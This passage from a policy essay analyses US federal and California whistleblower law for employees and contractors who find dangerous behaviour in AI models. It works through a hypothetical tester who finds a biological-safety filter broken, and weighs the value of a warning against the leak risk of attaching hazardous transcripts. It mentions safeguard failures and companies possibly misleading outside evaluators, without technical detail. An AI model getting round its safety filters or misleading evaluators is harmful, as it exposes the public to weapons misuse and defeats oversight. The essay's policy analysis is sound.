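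The tester may not need the reference, because the same draft would create new federal duties that companies could violate. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even if nobody is hurt. A frontier developer would have to report such an incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days of discovering it. The tester's manager did nothing for three weeks. If the broken filter counts as an incident, and the company discovered it when she told her manager, then the company had already missed the deadline when she wrote to the agency, and she could report that as a violation.

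This works only if a safeguard has failed. A company that released a dangerous model without promising any filter might have no incident to report, and the tester would again have to argue about section 2302. The draft's ban on false statements is also narrower than SB 53's because it covers only the transparency reports that developers publish with new models, so a lie in a press interview would not violate it.

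Two commentaries on the forum LessWrong rate the draft's whistleblower section highly. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* stresses that the section covers the whole industry, unlike the rest of the draft's rules for developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the section has no expiration date. Both points are right, but the developers' reporting duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 would still protect reports of violations after that, but far fewer rules would be in force.

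### Would SB 53's protections survive?

Section 121 of the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce general laws and rules about models already in use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes this ban as narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the section could still override the state laws on frontier developers.

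SB 53's employee protections would probably survive. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before releasing it, such as training it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. The draft does not list firing a tester as part of development. SB 53's whistleblower rules are also in the Labor Code, with their own definitions, so they could work without the transparency rules.

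A company would reply that the protections apply only to frontier developers and are part of a law about AI models, so they regulate development "specifically". That argument seems weaker, but it could add a year of litigation to a retaliation case. California's older statute, section 1102.5, is much safer because it applies to every employer and plainly counts as a general law.

The draft would limit reports of violations more than reports of dangers. An employee can't report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules if those rules no longer apply, though some rules about released models might still apply. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so employees could report breaches of the draft's new duties instead, which would fill part of the gap. But large developers would have up to a year to publish the frameworks that the draft requires, while section 121 has no such delay.

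Supporters of preemption want one national rulebook. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Scott Peters of California praises uniform standards as an alternative to fifty different state regimes. This argument has some merit for a developer's compliance office, but it is less persuasive for whistleblowing, because a company that retaliates against nobody can comply with every state's law at once. If Congress wants uniform rules on model development, it could add a sentence preserving state laws against retaliation.

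### The later bills

Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It covers transparency, audits and incident reports. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it contains "not one word" of the earlier whistleblower section, even though it lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. Under this bill, an employee could tell the government about a failed filter but would have no federal protection if the company found out.

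According to that commentary, the sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the state laws the July version would override. The override covers only transparency, audits and incident reporting, so SB 53's rules against retaliation should survive. But a Californian who wanted to report a violation would lose the state transparency rules without gaining any new federal protection.

Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. In a letter to the Senate that month, ARI (2026) and allied safety groups asked for, at a minimum, binding standards, independent evaluations and respect for stronger state laws. They listed whistleblower protections among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

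Three bills were competing by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. SB 53's employee protections should therefore remain in force under any of them.

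It is harder to tell whether the three bills would protect whistleblowers themselves. Hashim and colleagues don't mention the subject. Neither does *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. These omissions are weak evidence that the bills lack such protection, because short summaries of long bills often leave out employment provisions. To find out, a reader would need to check each bill's text for a ban on retaliation, and then whether the ban covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law.

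The bills would also give employees new people to report to, and S. 1792 may not protect reports to all of them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a worried tester might be able to talk in person to an official who understands the result. That official would very likely count as part of a regulatory agency, which is on S. 1792's list of recipients. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on private verification organizations, and S. 1792 doesn't list private auditors. An employee could argue that an auditor hired by the company works for it and has authority to investigate, but this is hard to reconcile with the auditor being independent. OpenAI's dispute with Korbak over his contacts with METR suggests how quickly such conversations can lead to accusations. A law that depends on auditors should protect the employees who speak to them.

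### The tester's case under each text

| Text | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who has protection | Dangers that break no law | Any member of Congress a recipient? | Rules on hazardous detail | The freelance tester's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force in California | Covered employees | Yes, if catastrophic | Uncertain | Some limits on release by the state, few on storage | Probably none |
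| S. 1792 and its near-copy, SA 6115 | In committee; amendment filed, no known vote | Employees and contractors, current and former | Yes, if the company failed to respond | Yes | None in S. 1792 | Strong |
| Great American AI Act draft | Discussion draft | The same people | Unclear | Yes | Restricted access to incident reports | Good if the company missed the 15-day deadline, otherwise doubtful |
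| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced, since revised | Nobody | No | No | Confidential incident reports | None under the bill |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Check the text | Check the text | Check the text | Check the text | State law still applies, so no worse than now |

S. 1792 would help this tester most, and it would help her more than a colleague on staff, whom SB 53 already covers. The ranking could change if, for example, the company had lied in its transparency report. The Great American AI Act draft would then give her a clear violation to report, while under S. 1792 alone she would still have to rely on the danger clause or find another federal law that the lie broke.

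### What "lawful" leaves out

S. 1792 and section 113 protect only a "lawful act". This limit seems reasonable, since Congress would not want to protect someone who broke into a colleague's account to find evidence. But it could also deny protection to a careful tester who reports a danger that breaks no law.

Federal trade-secret immunity applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. S. 1792 calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" but doesn't make that failure illegal. A company could therefore argue that a tester who included trade secrets in a danger report misappropriated them, and that she has no protection because her act was unlawful. A court might reject that argument on the ground that Congress can't have meant to deny protection to danger reports whenever they contained useful information. The bill would be better if it extended the immunity to the reports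 it protects.

The word is much less effective at keeping dangerous biological information from spreading, because sending a hazardous transcript to an official will often be legal. The main federal law against distributing instructions for weapons of mass destruction applies only if the sender intends them to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends this. A worried employee meets neither condition. S. 1792 has no provision on hazardous information, so it would protect someone who emailed the model's complete answers as fully as someone who sent a one-page summary.

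The Great American AI Act draft comes closer to dealing with the problem. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to protect incident reports from unauthorized access and limit them to staff who need to know. It would not require the center to read what members of the public send. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, so a carelessly written report might end up in dozens of offices. The Commerce Department could write rules for sending reports securely, but would not have to. A letter to Congress or the Labor Department would not go through this system, so these protections would not cover it.

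A retaliation complaint can itself spread hazardous details. The Labor Department must notify everyone named in the complaint, and its investigators normally handle disputes in areas such as aviation and workplace safety.

### Reports to any member of Congress

Under S. 1792 or section 113, the tester could write to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, even one on no relevant committee. This would remove the doubt about whether a member is a "federal authority" under SB 53. It would also give her somewhere to go if an agency ignored her or was too close to the company. If an official had approved a model's release, a member from the other party might be much more open than that official to evidence that the decision was wrong.

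That enthusiasm is also a risk, because neither bill requires a member's office to have secure storage or anyone who can recognize a hazardous passage. The tester would have the same protection whether she chose the member with the best security or the one with the largest following.

Removing individual members of Congress from the list of recipients would be an overreaction. Congress could instead make the permitted recipients depend on the type of information, as section 2302 does, and protect disclosures of technical weapons detail only when they go to a designated agency or a committee with secure facilities. Even without such a rule, the tester can ask her representative which committee could arrange for a specialist to see the evidence.

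## Weighing insider disclosure against the spread of hazardous knowledge

S. 1792 would protect a tester who emailed a model's complete answers to a representative, but a lawful disclosure can still do more harm than good. The balance depends partly on how often insiders' warnings lead someone to stop a danger and how often those warnings give an attacker something useful. The evidence on both is thin, and most of it comes from outside AI.

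### What the 40% figure measures

Advocates of stronger whistleblower laws often quote the statistic that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with only 16.5% for internal audits. Ganz and Koch give these figures in their best-practice guide, citing a law review article that cites a newspaper story. The figures originally come from the *2016 report to the nations*, for which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members about cases they had investigated.

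Tips were the first sign of 39.1% of those frauds, and internal audits caught 16.5%. But a tip could come from anyone, including a customer or a supplier, and employees provided only 51.5% of them. Multiplying 39.1% by 51.5% suggests that employees' tips exposed about 20% of the frauds, or about 26% if every anonymous tip also came from an employee. The law review article credits employees with all the tips, which roughly doubles their share.

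Newer and older data give similar results. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026), which covers 2,402 cases, found that tips exposed 43% of frauds and that 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees exposed about 24%. Internal audits exposed 15%. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that employees revealed 19% of the corporate frauds studied, auditors 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 6%. A summary of that research with the same title (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) emphasizes that no single group accounted for more than 20% of cases. It is fairer to say that employees expose about a fifth of detected fraud, which is still at least as much as auditors expose.

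Even a figure of one fifth may not apply to AI. In 90% of ACFE's recent cases, someone had stolen from their own employer or misused its resources. The employer was the victim, so it had good reason to welcome a tip. A tester who reports a dangerous model is accusing the employer, which may lose money if it delays a release.

The comparison between tips and audits also makes less sense at an AI company, because the tester is in effect the auditor. The company pays her to find dangerous results, but it's uncertain whether anyone acts on the ones she finds, and ACFE's percentages don't measure that.

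The surveys also leave out frauds that nobody detected, and the detection figures don't show how many tips were wrong. False alarms matter more in biology than in fraud, since each one may send hazardous files to more people. Speed also matters more, because a company can sometimes recover stolen money, but a warning a year after a dangerous release may be useless. Frauds exposed by tips had typically been running for 12 months, compared with 6 months for those caught by surveillance or monitoring.

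The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report fraud 10 to 30% of the money it collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Nobody offers a comparable reward for reporting that a model gives dangerous biological help. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards affected the detection of fraud against the government without producing more frivolous lawsuits. Without rewards, insiders in AI might come forward less often.

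I doubt this explains much of the 20%, though, because the median loss in ACFE's latest cases was $104,000, far too small for that kind of award. Testers may not need a reward to report, either. The legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed about 2,000 employees and concluded that rewards may be unnecessary, or even backfire, when people already feel a strong moral duty to report.

In ACFE's 2016 survey, tips exposed 47.3% of frauds at organizations with a hotline and 28.2% at those without. Size probably explains part of that gap, because 74.1% of larger organizations had hotlines, compared with 25.7% of small ones, and larger organizations differ in many other ways. But giving people somewhere to report probably makes some difference too.

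### The Soviet defectors

The best historical example of insiders exposing a biological danger comes from a state weapons program. In 1974, two years after signing a treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an agency that looked civilian and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. It ran the largest known offensive biological weapons program.

Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist in the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed that the program was ten times larger than Western governments had suspected, despite their spies, satellites and strong interest in the subject. Three years later the program's second-ranking scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

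Pasechnik's warning was useful long before the public heard the story, because the details reached the officials who needed them. Intelligence officers questioned him in private, and the American and British governments then pressed Moscow through diplomatic channels. A joint team visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibekov, by then known as Ken Alibek, published a memoir in 1999, ten years after Pasechnik defected.

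Biopreparat had existed for 15 years before Pasechnik left, and very few of its tens of thousands of employees ever warned the West. Many of them probably knew only their own part of the work, and anyone who talked risked much worse than dismissal. AI employees have far more freedom, but a government that relies on insiders may still wait a long time for one to come forward.

Pasechnik also had an unusually well-equipped recipient: an intelligence service, with secure rooms, access to weapons scientists, and other evidence to compare with a defector's story. A tester who writes to a state law office can't assume the office has any of these.

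### Has a warning ever spread the hazard?

There appears to be no documented case of a whistleblower's report giving an attacker usable biological detail. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people have been in a position to write such a report, and an attacker who benefited from one would be unlikely to mention it.

The nearest case concerns chemical weapons. A scientist who had exposed a secret state program later chose to publish technical details of what it had made. The details did not leak from an official channel. The case suggests that a sincere whistleblower may publish details that other experts would have kept secret.

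The better-documented harm comes from general talk about weapons. Lewis and colleagues describe this happening with Japan and al-Qaeda. Japan went on to use biological weapons in China, while al-Qaeda is not known to have produced a working one. Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

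No whistleblower was responsible for either case. Al-Qaeda was drawn by the message that the weapons were easy to make, and readers get more or less the same message from headlines about chatbots and bioweapons. AI developers now publish that message themselves, as Anthropic does in its danger ratings, so an insider who repeats it adds almost nothing to the hazard. Revealing which model has a broken filter, or which request gets past it, adds much more.

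People can also overestimate the harm a leaked page could do. Batalis points out that scientific papers and online guides already contain much of what a chatbot offers, and that an attacker still has to acquire materials, produce the weapon and release it. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, Western proposals before 2001 focused on physical control of dangerous organisms and on who had access to them, and did not emphasize controlling knowledge.

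This argument works well for most biological information but less well for a technical annex. A tester would want to send a transcript because the model had gone beyond public sources or had helped with practical steps that a beginner would otherwise get wrong.

### What insiders add to embedded evaluators

Until recently, outsiders checking a developer's claims about its models mostly had to rely on what employees told them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently on agreed subjects, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

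In some ways these evaluators are better placed than a worried employee, because criticizing the company is part of their job and they have no equity in it to lose. Outsiders also sometimes find what insiders keep quiet about. Volkswagen engineers knew for years that the company's diesel cars were rigged to pass emissions tests, but the scandal began when outside researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

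The new arrangements leave a lot uncovered for biology. None of the four organizations specializes in biosecurity, and six people can't look everywhere in a large company. Anthropic accidentally left the filters off on platforms for contractors, so an evaluator who tested only the public version of the model would have seen them working. An employee who knew about the setting could have told the evaluator where to look.

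Insiders therefore add less than they used to about how a model performed on an official test, but they still add a great deal when a problem falls outside the subjects the evaluators agreed to examine, or when someone has misled the evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues recommend both whistleblower protection and outside evaluation as ways to increase transparency. The fraud research also supports using both, since no single group found most of the fraud.

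Embedded evaluators can also remove the need for a report that contains hazardous details. If the company cooperates, an evaluator who already works there and has suitable expertise could check the test log on site, so the Attorney General's office wouldn't have to arrange for someone else to do it. The tester should let the office ask for this check, because SB 53 doesn't protect her if she goes to the evaluator herself.

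### A rule for adding a detail

A tester deciding whether to include a hazardous detail can compare what it would achieve with what it might cost. She should add it only if

**rise in the chance of action × harm averted > chance of a leak × harm from the leak**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that prompt action would avert 100 units of harm. A safe summary alone has a 20% chance of prompting that action, and adding a technical annex raises the chance to 30%, so the annex averts 10 more units of harm on average. Suppose also that a leak of the annex would do 300 units of harm. If the annex has a 5% chance of leaking, the expected harm is 15 units and the whistleblower should leave it out. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is 3 units and she should include it. Only the security of the channel differs between the two cases, so whether she should send the annex depends on how secure the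 channel is.

The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows what happens when other details of the case change.

| How the office gets the annex | Rise in the chance of action | Benefit | Chance of a leak | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 10 points | 10 | 5% | 15 | −5 |
| Secure channel, one reader | 10 points | 10 | 1% | 3 | +7 |
| The same, but the reader forwards it to four colleagues | 10 points | 10 | 4.9% | 14.7 | −4.7 |
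| Secure channel, but the office already has the pointers | 2 points | 2 | 1% | 3 | −1 |
| An expert reads it at the company | 9 points | 9 | 0.2% | 0.6 | +8.4 |

In the third row, each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file. The secure channel is safe enough with one reader, but with five it is almost as bad as ordinary email. With these numbers, the annex is worth sending if three people will read it, but not if four will. So the tester needs to know how the file will be sent and who will read it after the first official.

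The fourth row assumes that the pointers have already raised the chance of action from 20% to 28%, and the annex then adds only 2 percentage points. The tester should always compare the annex with the best report she could write without it, because a weak summary would make the annex look more valuable than it is. A positive result also doesn't show that an option is the best one available. The secure channel passes the test in the second row, but having an expert read the log at the company does better.

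She can also decide without knowing how many lives are at stake, as long as she can estimate how much worse a leak would be than the harm she hopes to prevent. In this example a leak would be three times worse, so to be worth attaching, the annex has to raise the chance of action by more than three times the chance of a leak. Doubling her estimate of both harms doesn't change the answer. A terrifying model is therefore not in itself a reason to attach the transcript, because the more dangerous the model's answers are, the more harm a leak would do.

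Doubt about the test result also matters less than it seems to, because if the model's advice turns out to be useless, acting on the warning prevents no harm, and leaking the advice does little.

### Where the rule can go wrong

The rule's obvious weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities. There are no published figures on how often a state law office leaks hazardous reports, or on how much more often officials act when they have seen a transcript. Suppose the tester can only estimate that the annex would raise the chance of action by 2 to 20 percentage points, and that the risk of a leak is 0.5% to 10%. Using the same invented harms, the benefit is 2 to 20 units and the expected harm from a leak is 1.5 to 30 units, so the ranges overlap and the rule can't settle the case.

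It can still show her what to work on. She has little control over the harm a weapon would do or an official's willingness to act, but she can do much more to reduce the risk of a leak, by asking for a secure channel or offering to show the evidence to one expert. If she can't get that risk low enough to be confident of the answer, she should leave the annex out for now.

Withholding the annex for now is important because the whistleblower can add details later but can't take them back. The formula treats a 1% chance of 300 units of harm as a loss of 3, although the real outcome will be either no harm or a disaster. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of that disaster's size. If a leak would do 3,000 units of harm instead of 300, the expected harm rises to 30 even through the secure channel, which is far too much to justify sending the annex. Sending the summary first lets her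 find out whether it is enough. The exception is a danger that could hurt people while she waits, but even then she can usually hold back most of the biology.

The harm from a leak can also change over time. While a public model's filter is broken, anyone who finds the right request can get the same answers, so a leaked transcript adds less to the danger. Once the company repairs the filter, the leaked copy may be the only source still open to outsiders. The answers' availability from the chatbot therefore stops being a reason to discount the harm of a leak if the tester's warning leads to a repair.

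The rule's result also depends on who estimates the benefits and harms. Suppose ten employees see the same result, and each privately estimates whether disclosing it would do more good than harm. If any of them can disclose it alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The employee who discloses the result may be sincere and still have made the largest error in estimating its effects.

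A company is biased against disclosure. It may count bad publicity as part of the harm from a leak and assume that its own staff would have fixed the problem anyway. An official who wants a strong case may undervalue secrecy. The tester could describe the biology only by category to a lawyer or a trusted colleague and ask for a separate estimate before sharing hers. If they disagree about whether the annex passes, she has good reason to begin without it.

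### Restraint and openness

Most biosecurity writers who favor restraint do not oppose reporting. Lewis and colleagues recommend considering how much a piece of information would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Kolt and colleagues, including the biosecurity researchers Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink, want developers to report much more than they do now. But they warn that criminals could intercept the reports and that even the intended recipients could misuse them. They suggest sharing information about dangerous capabilities with only some government bodies.

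O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a private warning gives the government and companies time to prepare before the public, and any attackers, learn what a model can do. In biology, they might use that time to repair a safeguard or develop a countermeasure. The argument is persuasive if the recipients act on the warning, but if they do nothing, secrecy protects only the company.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's promise to publish information about its models' capabilities, evaluations and risk levels "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. Both are reasonable grounds for leaving something out. But a reader who notices a gap can't tell which one applies, or whether the company has used either as an excuse, because someone would have to read the omitted passage to check whether it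 is hazardous.

Ganz and Koch argue that insiders matter so much in AI because few people outside the companies understand the technology or the culture. But they don't recommend that American law protect disclosures to the public, and they call such protection unprecedented in the United States. That isn't quite right, since Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, won his case after going to a reporter, though laws covering private-sector employees, such as SB 53, are much more restrictive. Their position at least shows that someone can support whistleblowers without supporting publication.

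Openness can also discourage the testing that reveals danger. Kolt and colleagues note that a legal duty to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The fear of leaks could have a similar effect if a company responds by running fewer biological tests or letting fewer people see the results. Either response would leave fewer insiders who know enough to give a warning. Rules should therefore require testing as well as disclosure, because a company that can choose not to test can avoid finding dangers it would have to disclose.

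Publishing the model's answers and the requests that produced them would help attackers immediately and teach most readers nothing they could use, so the case for withholding them is stronger. There is a stronger case for disclosing that a safeguard failed, how long the failure lasted and what the company told people in the meantime. Anthropic's account of the missing filters on its contractor platforms came after the repair. It included the dates, the approximate number of people with access and the results of its search for misuse, but little that would help attackers.

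But Anthropic decided when to publish that account and what to include. A company with more to hide could still call a failure too hazardous to describe long after fixing it. An independent biosecurity expert could read the withheld material and state publicly whether the hazard is real, without describing it. The expert would need the right to publish any disagreement with the company, and the company shouldn't be able to choose a replacement after an unwelcome answer.
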